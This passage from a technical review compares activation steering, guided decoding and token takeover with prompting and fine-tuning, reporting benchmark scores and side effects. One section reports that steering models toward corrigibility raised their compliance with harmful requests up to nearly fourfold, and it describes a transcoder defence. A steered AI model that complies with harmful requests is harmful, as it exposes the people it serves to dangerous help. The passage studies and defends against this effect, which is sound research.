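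Besides reducing fluency, steering can do damage by changing behaviours it does not target. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions changed the scores by about 0.007.

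About 64% of the variation in the effects lay along one axis, running mostly from brief to elaborate answers. The effects weren't always mutual. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer therefore can't predict side effects just by checking how similar two steering vectors are, because similarity is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

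Ong and colleagues found that these side effects grew almost in proportion to the steering strength, as long as the text stayed coherent. If the effects also add up over tokens, steering half as many tokens at twice the strength would leave them unchanged. In that case, they would come from the steering direction, and a sparser schedule would help only if it also reduced the total amount of steering or avoided the tokens where the side effects arise. Ong and colleagues steered every token, so they didn't test this.

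Steering towards a harmless goal can also weaken a model's refusals. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The table shows the results for a vector trained only on the corrigibility task. "Protected" means the same training method was applied to a modified version of the model.

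| Model | Corrigibility: unsteered | Corrigibility: steered | Corrigibility: protected | Harmful compliance: unsteered | Harmful compliance: steered | Harmful compliance: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1% | 79.7% | 79.6% | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 74.1% | 84.7% | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 84.1% | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |

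On the smaller Gemma model, ordinary steering raised corrigibility by less than 3 points, while harmful compliance nearly quadrupled. On Llama, it lowered corrigibility.

For the protected version, Yu and colleagues replaced part of one layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. They trained it to respond to corrigibility steering without changing the model's answers to harmful requests. On the Gemma models, the vector could change only 256 of the transcoder's 65,536 features. Most of the extra harmful compliance disappeared, even on three sets of requests not used in training.

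This steering is sparse in where it acts, but it still acts at every token. The protection also takes extra training, and developers have to decide beforehand which behaviour to protect. Yu and colleagues tested refusals, so their results don't show whether the transcoder also limits the many other side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

A developer can often get the same behaviour by prompting the model or training it further. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing these options. Another model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses a concept, how well it answers the question and how fluently it reads. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

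The table gives scores that Heyman and Vandeputte compiled for 500 concepts on each of two models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Constant push imitating a prompt, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
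| Token-specific push imitating a prompt, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The simple vectors did far worse than prompting, while the best trained method did slightly better than prompting. On the smaller model, that method's outputs expressed the concepts more clearly than the prompted outputs but answered the questions less well.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, arguing that their features can outperform simple baselines. It chooses a separate strength for each feature, which gives steering a degree of freedom that prompts lack.

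Small changes to the test matter too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B with the same kinds of concepts but shorter replies and different instructions. A method called a shift adapter came close in that test, with 0.867. These scores don't show where the shift adapter would rank in the table above.

The advantage over prompting disappears when a broader set of side effects is measured. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and combined eleven measures of side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals. No activation steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unsteered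 model on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Token-specific push, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering lets a developer get stronger expression of a concept than the prompt did, but the output becomes less relevant and less fluent. These losses are larger when the prompts are in another language. When steering used the difference between average activations, both losses more than doubled, while the gain in concept expression stayed the same.

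Developers can combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte prompted models to use a particular format and also applied token-specific steering at one layer. Phi-3-mini followed the instruction 90% of the time, up from 73% with the prompt alone, and Gemma-2-9B improved from 86% to 93%. The output of both models became slightly less coherent.

The main comparisons with prompting involve steering that isn't deliberately sparse. In the coin-flip study, random steering at a rate of about 0.3 beat a carefully written prompt for toxicity and fear, and a rate of about 0.7 did so for sadness. But Eshraghi and colleagues appear to have used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was at a disadvantage.

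Guided decoding can sometimes replace fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3 base models matched their instruction-trained versions on most benchmarks when a controller steered 20% to 40% of tokens. Llama base models caught up on harmlessness but not on helpfulness or honesty, partly because they wrote less fluently to begin with. The controller only reweights the base model's own likely words, so it can't do much if none of them is good.

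### Choosing a form of sparse control

Activation steering, guided decoding and token takeover (in which a second model writes selected tokens) are sparse in different ways. Researchers have tested them on different tasks with different metrics, so the table compares what they require and where they work, not how well they perform.

| | Sparse activation steering | Gated guided decoding | Token takeover |
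|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's internal activations | Next-token probabilities and a value model | A signal for the gate, usually token probabilities, and a second model that can continue the text |
| What is sparse | The tokens that receive a push, often at one layer | The tokens whose probabilities change | The tokens or passages that the second model writes |
| Hidden computation | Finding a direction and tuning its strength | Training the value model, keeping it in memory and scoring candidates | Reading the text so far with the second model, and running it at every token if the gate compares predictions |
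| Best-supported use | Shifting tone, such as reducing toxicity | Making small models' replies more harmless or helpful | Helping a small model with mathematics |
| Known failure | Weakens other behaviours, including refusals, and becomes incoherent at high strength | Misses confident mistakes and follows errors in the value model | Can spoil correct solutions, or need so much help that the stronger model alone would be better |

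A developer's level of access to the model may determine which method to use before performance becomes a consideration. A developer who runs an open model can use any of the three methods. If a hosted service reveals only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, activation steering is impossible, but takeover can still work if the service lets the developer insert words and continue the reply. If the service returns only finished text, the developer can only prompt the model or check each reply and request another if needed.
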